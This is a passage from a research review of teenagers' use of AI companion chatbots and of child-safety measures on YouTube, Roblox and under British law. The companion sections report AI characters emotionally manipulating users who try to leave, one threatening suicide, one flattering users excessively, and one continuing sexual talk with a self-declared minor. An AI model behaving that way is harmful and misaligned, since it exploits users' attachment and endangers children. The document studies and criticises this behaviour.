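The most detailed evidence about teenagers comes from Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums. Keyword searches weighted towards attachment, distress and overuse cut these to 9,884. A language model then picked out posts whose writers were probably aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams, and extracted quotations from them. The researchers kept only quotations that matched the original post word for word, which left 17,053 from 3,930 posts. Software grouped these by meaning, and two researchers read the groups and arranged them into 53 topics.

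The posts can show what form dependence takes, but not how common it is, because they were collected by searching for it. Nobody verified the writers' ages either. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was correct about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed roughly a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

Some writers had given up sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. One had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Another did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it, because they were too busy thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. One sometimes couldn't tell whether something they remembered had happened in real life or in a chat.

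Leaving was hard partly because the characters appeared to mind. When one writer mentioned going away for a while, the character seemed upset. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if this hurt the chatbot. This writer already knew that the chatbot was not real, so a notice saying that it was a machine would not have helped. Such a notice may not help many others either. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) found that 77% of the 13- to 18-year-olds surveyed already rejected the idea that companions can feel, although 56% believed that they can think or understand.

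The provider also holds the conversations and characters that a user would want to keep when leaving. Some writers copied out old conversations by hand to continue with the same characters in another account. One thought that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion, and one kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. However, an earlier study of posts about Character.AI, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), found that teenagers tended to stop using it once they recognised the harm, returned to offline life or ran into new restrictions.

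Young adults describe more extreme behaviour by companions. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with companions. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences, so these cases are probably not typical.

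### What happens when the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained what the researchers judged to be emotional manipulation. In some, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, whose maker sells it as an aid to well-being, produced none.

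The audit doesn't establish that anyone designed these replies. Language models learn from fiction in which lovers protest when they part, so a model playing a devoted character may do the same without being instructed to. But Flourish's result shows that a provider can prevent such replies.

In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. When the companion wished them well, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When it pleaded with them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, therefore amounts to less than two minutes after the goodbye.

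Participants stayed out of curiosity or to object, rather than from enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving. Guilt is unlikely to keep someone talking after only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. The teenagers on Reddit had known their companions for longer and did report guilt, so the effect on an attached child could be larger. The participants were all adults, though some of the Australian children in eSafety's survey also said that a chatbot had tried to keep them talking.

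The tactic can also hurt the company. In a further experiment, again with adults, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that tracks only session length would overestimate the tactic's benefit.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

The randomised trials enrolled adults or university students, so for children they are indirect evidence at best. In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365. Those who talked to the AI found the conversations pleasant, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life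 and lower in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

Dwelling on personal matters every day might make people lonelier, even if they do it in a diary. The control group had no daily task, so this trial can't separate that effect from the effect of talking to a machine.

A smaller trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), did include a diary. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept the diary, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot still left students in a better mood than the diary did. The researchers suggest that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot offers no real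 chance to give it.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no overall effect in either direction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Companions therefore aren't habit-forming for everyone who tries them, though people paid to try one are unlikely to resemble a teenager who went looking for one.

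Heavy chatbot use appears to be linked to greater loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run with OpenAI, that assigned 981 people with an average age of 40 to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT. Those who spent more time on it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with people. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have been a symptom of these problems rather than their cause. A 12-month study of adults, described by Hedrih (2026), suggests that lonely people turned to chatbots and that this use may later have made them lonelier.

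In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between a human and an AI listener, then assigned them one at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Most teenagers who use companions have chosen them, so trials that assign a chatbot to everyone may understate the comfort these teenagers get. Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In what appears to be the same group of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

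### How good is the evidence of benefit?

The best evidence in favor of companions is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by a team that included the three researchers behind the goodbye study. It reports that companions relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person did. Its participants, also adults, talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Both this and the French result could be true if a conversation helps for an evening but a month of conversations displaces time with friends.

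The evidence that companions help teenagers comes mainly from teenagers' own accounts. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, writers turned to a companion when their parents were unavailable, their friends did not know what to say or an appointment was too far off. One tried out different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. These accounts carry some weight because they turned up in a search aimed at problems. But nobody measured whether the practice made later conversations go better, and people for whom it failed may not have written about it.

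Texting a classmate may well be better than talking to a chatbot, but a bullied 13-year-old may have no classmate to text, so that child needs a different comparison from the one in the student trial. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, accepts that companions could be valuable for more isolated people. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that children with poor relationships are also the most drawn to an affectionate chatbot, so those with the most to gain may also be at the greatest risk. Benefit and risk can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use.

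There is fairly good evidence that companions give adults short-term comfort, but the evidence for minors is anecdotal. Lasting benefit is unproven at any age.

### When the companion changes or disappears

A company can end or alter these relationships without intending to. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users reported reactions resembling grief after Replika removed erotic role-play. In the Reddit posts, one writer described a character as dead after an update, although the account still existed. Another wanted the character back, with its emojis and excited punctuation.

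Safety measures can cause the same distress. One writer had used an app to cope with mental health problems, then lost access for being a minor. Many of the writers who discussed age limits accepted the need to block sexual material but objected to losing everything else at once. Character.AI's bankruptcy could cause similar distress, since the buyer is not supposed to receive the accounts of users under 18. None of the writers' descriptions shows how long the grief lasted or how many children felt it.

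The more young users depend on a companion, the stronger the case for its provider to change it, but the more the change will hurt them.

### One change for every conversation

A companion's provider controls one side of every conversation, which is the great advantage companions have over older platforms. YouTube could change its recommendations for everyone at once, but it could not change what uploaders made, and Roblox could not directly change how strangers behaved in its chat. If a companion's replies encourage dependence, its provider can retrain the model or rewrite the system prompt, and every user's next reply comes from the corrected version. In SAFE-Teen, adding a teen-aware prompt prevented most of the failures on emotional dependence.

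A correction to a companion's model reaches almost every conversation, but there are exceptions. Bad replies already in a conversation can still influence later ones. User-made characters have their own instructions, which the correction does not change, and a copy of the model that someone runs on a home computer stays as it was.

A bad update spreads as fast as a good one. Suppose a million minors each have ten exchanges a day with one service, and 0.1% of those exchanges fail. That is 10,000 failures a day. An update that halves the rate prevents 5,000 failures on its first day. One that triples the rate adds 20,000, more than any single groomer or uploader could cause in that time, and possibly before anybody has complained.

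In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said the new version flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had already reached users of all ages, but the withdrawal covered all of them too.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Namvarpour and colleagues recount that users who had become attached to the old model's personality protested, and that OpenAI restored it for paying users. A teenager without a subscription did not get it back. Since GPT-4o tended to get worse in long conversations about delusions, the replacement may have protected some users while taking a companion away from others.

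## Which measures reduced harm on children's platforms?

Companies that run children's platforms have restricted what users can say, separated children from adults, deleted videos and changed what uploaders earn. Most of these measures changed something countable. Showing that fewer children came to harm is much harder, because it requires measuring harm before and after each change and reasonably estimating what would have happened without it.

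### Leaving the dangerous feature out

Some early online worlds for children had no open chat between strangers. In Disney's Toontown Online, which opened in 2003, strangers could talk only by picking ready-made phrases from a menu. Club Penguin offered a similar menu, along with a mode in which children typed their own messages and an allow-list blocked every word that no one had approved.

If chat is limited to a menu of phrases about the game, an adult can't use it to ask where a child lives or suggest another app. An allow-list of words is less strict, since users can combine harmless words into a harmful question. The case for both measures is based on what the software permits rather than on counts of groomed children, but it is strong within the service itself. Both also prevent children from talking freely with one another, which gives older children a reason to go elsewhere.

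Roblox has kept parts of this approach. Users can't send pictures or videos in its chat, and in 2026 Roblox introduced accounts for users aged 5 to 8 with all communication turned off by default.

YouTube Kids restricts what children can watch. Ofcom stated in May 2026 that exposure to harmful content was "much lower" there than on the main YouTube service, but Ofcom's survey results are more mixed. In a pilot study of 190 primary school pupils aged 8 to 11, reported in *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 48% of those who had seen bullying, hateful, violent or similar content in the previous four weeks named YouTube as a source, and 6% named YouTube Kids. In the main survey, however, the share of exposed 11- and 12-year-olds who named YouTube Kids rose from 8% in spring 2025 to 17% at the end of the year.

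Counting how often children name each service exaggerates the difference in risk if more of them use YouTube than YouTube Kids. Suppose that 80 children in a group of 100 use YouTube and 10 use YouTube Kids, and that one user in five sees something harmful on each. Sixteen children would name YouTube and two would name YouTube Kids, even though the services are equally risky. Parents who choose the children's app may also supervise more closely. YouTube Kids is probably safer because its selection of videos is narrower, but these surveys can't establish how much safer.

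### YouTube's clean-up after 2017

After the Elsagate reports, YouTube relied on automatic detection, outside experts who flag videos, and penalties for channels that repeatedly broke its rules. In mid-2021, Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues checked the 929 videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing, and reported the results in *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022). Almost four years after the scandal, 58.8% were still online. About 41% had disappeared, twice the 20.5% recorded in May 2019. One video still online, in which a vampire bites Elsa, had 7.6 million views.

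Uploaders delete videos too, so estimating how many disturbing videos YouTube removed requires a comparison with suitable children's videos. The two counts of suitable videos conflict. Papadamou and colleagues found nearly 10% of them offline, but two years later Gkolemi and colleagues found 1,505 of 1,513 still available. Unless many uploaders restored their videos, one of the counts is wrong. The later count would suggest that YouTube caused nearly all the disappearances among the disturbing videos, but while the conflict is unresolved, we can't tell how much of the decline YouTube caused.

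YouTube had terminated 28.5% of the channels that uploaded the disturbing videos, mostly citing its rules on spam, deception and misleading content. It gave that reason for terminating 17.7% of the channels with disturbing videos, but also 7.4% of those with suitable videos, so some of the channels with disturbing videos would probably have been removed even without a campaign to protect children.

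Gkolemi and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out suspicious channels at creation, before any child has watched a video. It had an 87% chance of ranking a random disturbing channel above a random suitable one. Moderators could use the ranking to decide which new channels to examine first. It would be a poor basis for automatic bans, because suitable channels vastly outnumber disturbing ones and even a small error rate would ban many of them.

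A suitable video can also come with an unsuitable advert. *Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?* (2022) found at least one inappropriate advert on 26.9% of 24,600 videos that were safe for young children. In the 2020 analysis of videos that young children had watched on the main site, the share was 20%. The samples differ too much to show that the problem was growing, but YouTube plainly hadn't solved it.

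### The 2019 privacy settlement

YouTube's most thoroughly studied change followed a privacy case. In September 2019 YouTube paid $170 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had collected children's data without parental consent. From January 2020, uploaders had to declare which of their videos were made for children. On those videos YouTube stopped showing personalised adverts and turned off features such as comments, notifications and playlists. According to Collins in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*, some of these obligations went further than the law required.

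Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared changes at children's channels with changes at the others, a method called difference-in-differences. If the children's channels went from 10 videos a month to 9 while the others went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be a loss of two videos a month, not one. This method removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, but not of anything that affected only children's channels, such as extra demand from young children when schools closed in 2020.

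The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* estimates that children's channels produced 18% fewer videos and lost 20% of their views. The share of original content fell by 9%, and the use of captions written by people fell by 28%. In the 2024 version, views fell by 36% for the smallest quarter of children's channels, while the largest quarter lost almost none.

The settlement very probably caused these changes, but the researchers did not measure whether children were better off. A smaller supply could mean fewer counterfeit cartoons or fewer counting songs. The fall in original content and captions suggests that quality fell somewhat, though toddlers may also benefit from watching less YouTube.

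The new label also gave uploaders a reason to be dishonest. When some creators tried turning off personalised adverts before the change, their advertising prices fell by 60% to 90%. An uploader who doesn't declare that a cartoon is for children can keep the higher price, unless YouTube's software or the FTC detects the omission. Gkolemi and colleagues found that 25% of the suitable channels carried the "made for kids" label, compared with 3% of the disturbing ones. The settlement may therefore have cut the income of honest children's channels more than that of the channels behind Elsagate.

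The FTC can seek penalties for wrong labels, which its guidance put at up to $42,530 per video. Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had mislabelled children's videos, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*. An anonymous uploader in another country faces a much lower risk of being penalized.

YouTube had also raised the minimum size at which a channel earns advertising revenue. Johnson and colleagues cite research that found this drove some creators away and reduced the number of videos. Such a rule makes throwaway channels less attractive, because a new channel earns nothing at first. But again, the research measured how many videos people made, not how many of them frightened children.

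### Age checks for chat on Roblox

Since January 2026, Roblox has required an age check for chat, which usually estimates the user's age from their face. The check places users in age bands that determine whom they can talk to in a game.

| Age according to the check | Permitted chat partners in games |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody by default; users under 13 if a parent allows it |
| 9 to 12 | Users under 16 |
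| 13 to 15 | Users aged 9 to 17 |
| 16 and 17 | Users aged 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | Users aged 16 and over |

The bands prevent most conversations between younger children and adults they don't know, provided the age check gets both ages roughly right. They don't fully separate minors from adults. Users in every band can talk to "trusted friends" of other ages, and even without that exception, a 24-year-old can talk to a 16-year-old.

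The software's age estimates for users under 18 were off by 1.4 years on average in tests by a British certification body. If errors in both directions are equally common and follow a bell curve, about 4% of children who had just turned 15 would pass for adults and could chat with adults of any age. About 1% of those who had just turned 12 would pass for 16 or older. Even these small shares would amount to a great many children on a service with tens of millions of minors. Parents can correct a child's age once.

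For grooming, the opposite mistake, taking an adult for a child, is worse, and an average error for minors doesn't measure it. The software is unlikely to mistake a man of 40 for a 14-year-old, but he could use an account on which a child has already passed the check. Roblox acknowledged to Ofcom that people use other people's accounts and share devices with siblings, so its software looks for signs that a user's behaviour doesn't match the recorded age and can require a second check.

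By the middle of 2026, 57% of daily users had completed an age check, up from 45% in January. The remaining 43% could not use the official chat. This restriction probably prevented some grooming, however inaccurate the age estimates were. It also made the platform less sociable, and daily users fell by 9% in the year to the third quarter. The checks may have contributed to the fall, but games also lose popularity for other reasons.

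Roblox told Ofcom in spring 2026 that it was still assessing the overall impact of the checks. Australia's regulator, eSafety, had by then been pressing the company for longer than Ofcom had. eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming* records that the company promised in 2025 that, by the end of that year, it would make the accounts of Australian users under 16 private by default and stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent.

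When eSafety tested the service in 2026, adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could reply to one another on forums outside the games. Anyone could see a child's list of connections and a profile that might mention the child's interests. A connection request puts an adult's name in front of a child before they have talked, and the visible profile could give the adult a friendly topic to start with.

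These tests found open routes around the chat restrictions but did not measure how many adults had used them. Roblox maintained that it was meeting its legal obligations and, according to The Nightly's *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety* (2026), that it had delivered on its commitments. In August it nevertheless gave eSafety a court-enforceable undertaking to close the gaps within three months and to hire an independent auditor to assess its safeguards, including the age checks. The audit could produce the first outside evidence on how well those safeguards work.

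### Britain's legal duties

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that children are likely to use to prevent them from seeing pornography and content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The services must also protect children from other harmful material, such as bullying and violence. Ofcom asked large samples of children the same questions before and after these rules took effect.

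Ofcom surveyed children in spring 2025 and again in November and December. It put most of the questions about harm to 11- to 17-year-olds, of whom there were 1,396 in the first survey and 1,625 in the second.

| Share of children | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw at least one kind of harmful content in four weeks (ages 11–17) | 70% | 73% |
| Saw at least one of the most harmful kinds (11–17) | 30% | 31% |
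| Saw bullying content (11–17) | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset, scared or disturbed them (11–17) | 29% | 24% |
| Had to prove their age (8–17, with a social media profile) | 41% | 51% |
| Used a service with a minimum age of at least 13 (8–12) | 90% | 90% |

With samples of this size, the results in the first row are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about six points. A large fall is therefore very unlikely. This rough calculation treats the children as a simple random sample, which they weren't, so the true range is somewhat wider.

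A survey could still miss an improvement, because a child who saw 40 bullying posts in the first four-week period and four in the second would count as exposed both times. Exposed children remembered nearly five different kinds of harmful content on average, and that number did not fall either, but Ofcom did not ask how often they had seen each kind.

The fall from 29% to 24% is more encouraging, and larger than chance would usually produce. Ofcom suggests that children may have seen less of the worst material, but warns that memory affects the answers. Some children may also have become harder to shock.

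In October 2026 Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reviews that the Act requires at least every three years. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the report found no significant change in the share of children exposed to such content during the first nine months of the duties, and no new evidence that the effects on them had become more or less severe. The report may rest partly on the same surveys, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

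The law may still have had an effect. There was no comparison group of British children whom it didn't cover, and exposure might have risen without it. Children's use of TikTok and Snapchat grew between the two surveys, as did the share of exposed children who named each service as a source. But anyone who claims that the duties reduced children's exposure on the big platforms in the first months has to explain why children didn't notice a reduction.

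### Feeds, the main route to harm

One explanation is that companies mostly did not change their feeds. Ofcom asked children who had seen harmful content how they came across one particular piece of it. In the second survey, 35% of them, or about a quarter of all the 11- to 17-year-olds surveyed, said it appeared while they were scrolling through their feed. This was the most common answer. Another 21% had seen it in comments, 13% in an online game and 10% in a group chat, while only 1% had searched for it.

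The feed's share varied by service, from 57% on TikTok and 51% on Instagram to 24% on YouTube. On Facebook, comments were the most common route. Among exposed children, 22% of 11- and 12-year-olds had met the content while playing an online game, compared with 10% of older children. Games were the most common setting in the pilot study with primary school pupils. None of those pupils remembered seeing such content while using AI, but the pilot was small and few of them may have used AI.

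In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to six services and demanded safer feeds, among other things. Meta promised to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube said their feeds were already safe for children and promised no significant changes. Ofcom opened an investigation of TikTok in July (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*). The surveys therefore measured what companies chose to do under the law, and children may benefit if regulators force companies to do more.

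Safer feeds are not certain to reduce harm. Children spend much of their time online in feeds, so much of what they see online, good or bad, reaches them that way. If a company cleaned up its feed but left the comments alone, bullying might continue under the videos. Feeds are the obvious place to try next, but no platform has yet supplied a before-and-after test.

Some responses to exposure also improved, but this did not obviously reduce exposure itself. The share of exposed children who told an adult rose from 10% to 15%, and from 9% to 21% among 11- and 12-year-olds. Only 12% of exposed children reported the content to the service, and 27% of those who did heard that the service would look into it, up from 13%.

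### Age checks under the Act

Visible age checks also became more common, but most children with a profile had not noticed one stronger than a question about their date of birth. By January 2026, 43% of the children who recalled having to prove their age had met a stronger check, up from 25% in July 2025. Only 51% of children with a profile recalled being asked to prove their age, so roughly 22% of those with a profile had noticed a stronger check. Some services also estimate age in the background, which children can't see.

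The checks also did not keep young children off the large platforms. Nine in ten 8- to 12-year-olds still used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more. Some watched YouTube through a parent-supervised account, which the rules allow. Ofcom has told the government it would need clearer powers to make companies enforce their own minimum ages.

Age checks have probably reduced harm more at sites devoted to one kind of harmful material. Britain's ten most popular pornography sites now use them. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (August 2026) announced that several sites dedicated to content harmful to children had either introduced checks or blocked British users. Such a site can put all its content behind one check, and children have no legitimate reason to enter, so a working check should stop most accidental visits.

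Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that "when implemented properly, highly effective age checks work". The full document, Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, more cautiously describes its results as early findings. Age checks on one service can't prevent exposure on others. At the end of 2025, 11% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had seen pornography online in the past four weeks, and they may have seen some of it on ordinary social media.

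Some children also get round the checks. In Ofcom's research, 16% said they could and 5% said they had. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, but this is a poor measure of evasion because some wanted privacy or foreign television, and 11% of all the children gave no reason. A VPN also doesn't help a child avoid a check that applies everywhere, as Roblox's does.

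### When harm moves to another service

Counting harm on only one service makes a measure look more effective than it is if some of the harm moves to another service. Suppose that adults groom 1,000 children a year through a game. New age checks stop 600 of these cases, but 250 of them happen on another service instead. The game's operator can truthfully report a 60% fall, but the number of these children who are groomed on any service has fallen by only 35%. The checks were still worth having, since displacement would cancel their benefit only if all 600 cases happened elsewhere.

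Johnson and colleagues cite two experiments with adults that suggest how much ordinary use shifts to other platforms. In one, people who could not use YouTube turned to other social media. In the other, people who cut back on a group of apps that included YouTube spent about half of the freed time on other apps. Offenders may be more persistent than ordinary users because they are looking for children and will go wherever they can find them.

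Displacement is a particular risk when rules cover only some services. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, but exempted Roblox, Discord and the game store Steam, according to SBS's *Roblox to introduce age-guessing tech ahead of Australia's youth social media ban* (2025). Roblox and Discord both figure in the American grooming cases. To find out whether the ban made children safer, researchers would have to ask children about all the services they use, including the exempt ones, because a count of closed accounts would show only that the ban had been enforced. Britain, which announced plans for its own ban in June 2026, will face the same difficulty in measuring its effect.

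Ofcom's surveys are helpful here because their main exposure figure covers many services combined. Among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the share naming Facebook fell from 30% to 23%, while the share naming TikTok rose from 35% to 42%. Researchers looking only at Facebook might have considered its decline a success. But fewer children were using Facebook, and total exposure barely changed, so children may have encountered much of the harm on TikTok instead.

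A strict service's protections are also limited when adults can persuade children to move to a less protected one. Roblox introduced its chat checks in January 2026. That spring, Snapchat, the service that British police name most often in grooming cases, promised to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended protections against grooming and to back them with stronger age checks. It began introducing its measures only in November, according to Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*. For most of the year, an adult who persuaded a child to leave Roblox for Snapchat was taking them to a service with weaker protections than Ofcom wanted.

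### Ranking the measures

The order below reflects how good the evidence is that each measure reduced harm to children, not how well somebody studied it.

| Measure | Best evidence | Was there less harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removing a function, such as free chat with strangers or picture sharing | What the software makes impossible | Almost certainly on that service; elsewhere unknown |
| 2. Age checks on pornography and other single-purpose sites | Ofcom's early assessment | Probably, though some children get round them |
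| 3. Age-matched chat on Roblox | The design of the age bands, and the 43% of daily users without chat | Plausibly; no measured result |
| 4. A separate children's service, YouTube Kids | Surveys without a fair comparison group | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| 5. Removing disturbing videos from YouTube | A later check of 929 videos | A little; most were still online in 2021 |
| 6. Britain's duties on large platforms | Surveys before and after | No fall in the share of children exposed |
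| 7. Limits on personalised adverts and features on YouTube | A study with a comparison group | Unknown; nobody measured harm |

YouTube's privacy settlement ranks last despite having the most rigorous study, because that study addresses a different question. The settlement was also meant to protect children's data, and it may well have done so. The top-ranked measure has hardly any statistics behind it, but nobody needs a trial to know that a child can't send a photograph through a chat that has no function for sending photographs. The next four measures do need trials, because they depend on a classifier being accurate, a company being diligent or a user being honest.

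The third and fourth places in the ranking could easily change. If the auditor in Australia finds that few adults get past the age checks, and reports of grooming per child also fall without rising on other services, Roblox's measure would rank higher. If adults commonly use borrowed accounts, it would rank much lower.

Roblox could have tested whether its age checks reduced grooming. It introduced them in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in the first week of December 2025 and in the rest of the world a month later. During that month, researchers could have compared the change in confirmed grooming cases in the first three countries with the change elsewhere, just as Johnson and colleagues compared two groups of YouTube channels. One month would probably have been too short, because grooming is rare and children report it late. A six-month rollout would have provided much better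 evidence, but it would have left some children without the checks for longer.

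## Which measures reduce harm from companions?

The best-supported safety measures on children's platforms removed a function, such as free chat with strangers. Children seldom used reporting tools, and protections tied to age failed whenever a child typed a false date of birth. If companions follow the same pattern, limits built into the product should reduce harm more than warnings and reporting tools, and weak age checks should undermine every protection that applies only to minors.

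So far there is no good evidence that any measure on a companion service has reduced injuries to children. A few measures have lowered failure rates in tests. For most of the others, we know only that a company adopted them.

### Closing open-ended chat

Character.AI made the biggest change. In late October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune reported that until then the company limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced that time. For accounts the company knows belong to minors, this resembles removing picture sharing from a children's chat, because it removes the conversations that could turn sexual.

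Character.AI replaced open chat for teenagers with Stories, which YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes as a choose-your-own-adventure format. The user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. This resembles the menus of ready-made phrases in early online worlds for children. Fixed choices make it hard for a child to steer a story towards sex, but the story itself can still be unsuitable. For example, minors' accounts could open the Epstein scenes.

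The change also protects only the children whom Character.AI recognises as children. Bloomberg Government reported doubts about its age checks the day after the announcement, and Kentucky later alleged that users could still get in with a false date of birth. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, also describes the age limits as easy to evade. It cites TikTok videos in which young people share funny conversations and characters they have made. Some of these users may be 18 or older, so the videos are weak evidence of how many minors remain. Character.AI could have provided much better evidence by publishing the number of suspected minors it kept finding in adult accounts.

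### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI and Meta use software that estimates a user's age from behaviour and account details. This avoids relying on a typed date of birth, but the software mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and that its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. 10,000 minors get the adult version, and 45,000 adults get the version for teenagers. The company could lower its threshold for classifying a user as a minor and miss only 5,000 minors, but it might misclassify 100,000 adults. Those adults complain or cancel their subscriptions, while a minor who gets the adult version has no reason to complain. A company that responds to complaints and cancellations will therefore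 tend to give more minors the adult version.

The minors whom age prediction misses may also be the ones at greater risk, because a 15-year-old who spends the night in romantic role-play behaves more like the service's adult users than one who asks about algebra does.

An imperfect age check can still stop some children. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), an interview study of how children get round age checks on social media, found that the children considered typed birth dates and selfie-based age estimates easy to bypass. Some had lied about their age for years. But one 13-year-old did not try the face check because she was unsure whether her parents would allow it, and another thought the rules were probably there for a reason.

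Children sometimes state their age in the conversation. In one of the Reddit posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, a user told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, and the chatbot continued using sexual language. Software that processes every message should detect such a statement, and acting on it requires no photograph or identity document.

### Parental controls and alerts

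In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. It has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). It can also alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who said she had cut herself and wanted to go deeper. The tester spent 15 minutes discussing self-harm without triggering an alert. A half-hour conversation on another account, which included a plan to "end it", also triggered no alert. Some of the other guardrails worked, but Common Sense Media concluded that the product posed an "unacceptable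 risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

The test proves that alerts can fail in conversations where a parent would plainly want one, but it can't establish how often. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that two of four linked parent accounts received no warning in what appears to be the same test. That result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from below 10% to above 90%. The published examples also didn't cover false alarms, which would rise if OpenAI made the system more sensitive.

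Alerts and controls also work only if a parent knows which product the child uses. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts by parents and teenagers on Reddit. The two groups mentioned general assistants about equally often, but parents mentioned companion platforms roughly half as often as teenagers did. The comparison includes only about 140 posts by parents, and people who post about a problem aren't typical, but the result agrees with eSafety's survey of parents.

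A control that stays on until a parent turns it off is therefore better than one a parent has to find and turn on, because it protects a child even if the parent has never heard of the product.

### Referrals, reminders and time limits

Crisis referrals fail less often in tests than they used to, at least when a user openly mentions suicide. But a referral helps only if the child uses it, and none of the tests followed real children to see whether they called.

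There is even less evidence that reminders reduce harm. Character.AI told eSafety that it notified users under 18 after they had spent an hour on the service, but this shows only that it adopted the measure, not that those users spent less time there. Users may also stop noticing reminders, as Common Sense Media's testers did with a similar warning. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, cites a paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo titled *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*. A lonely child may take such a reminder as a rejection.

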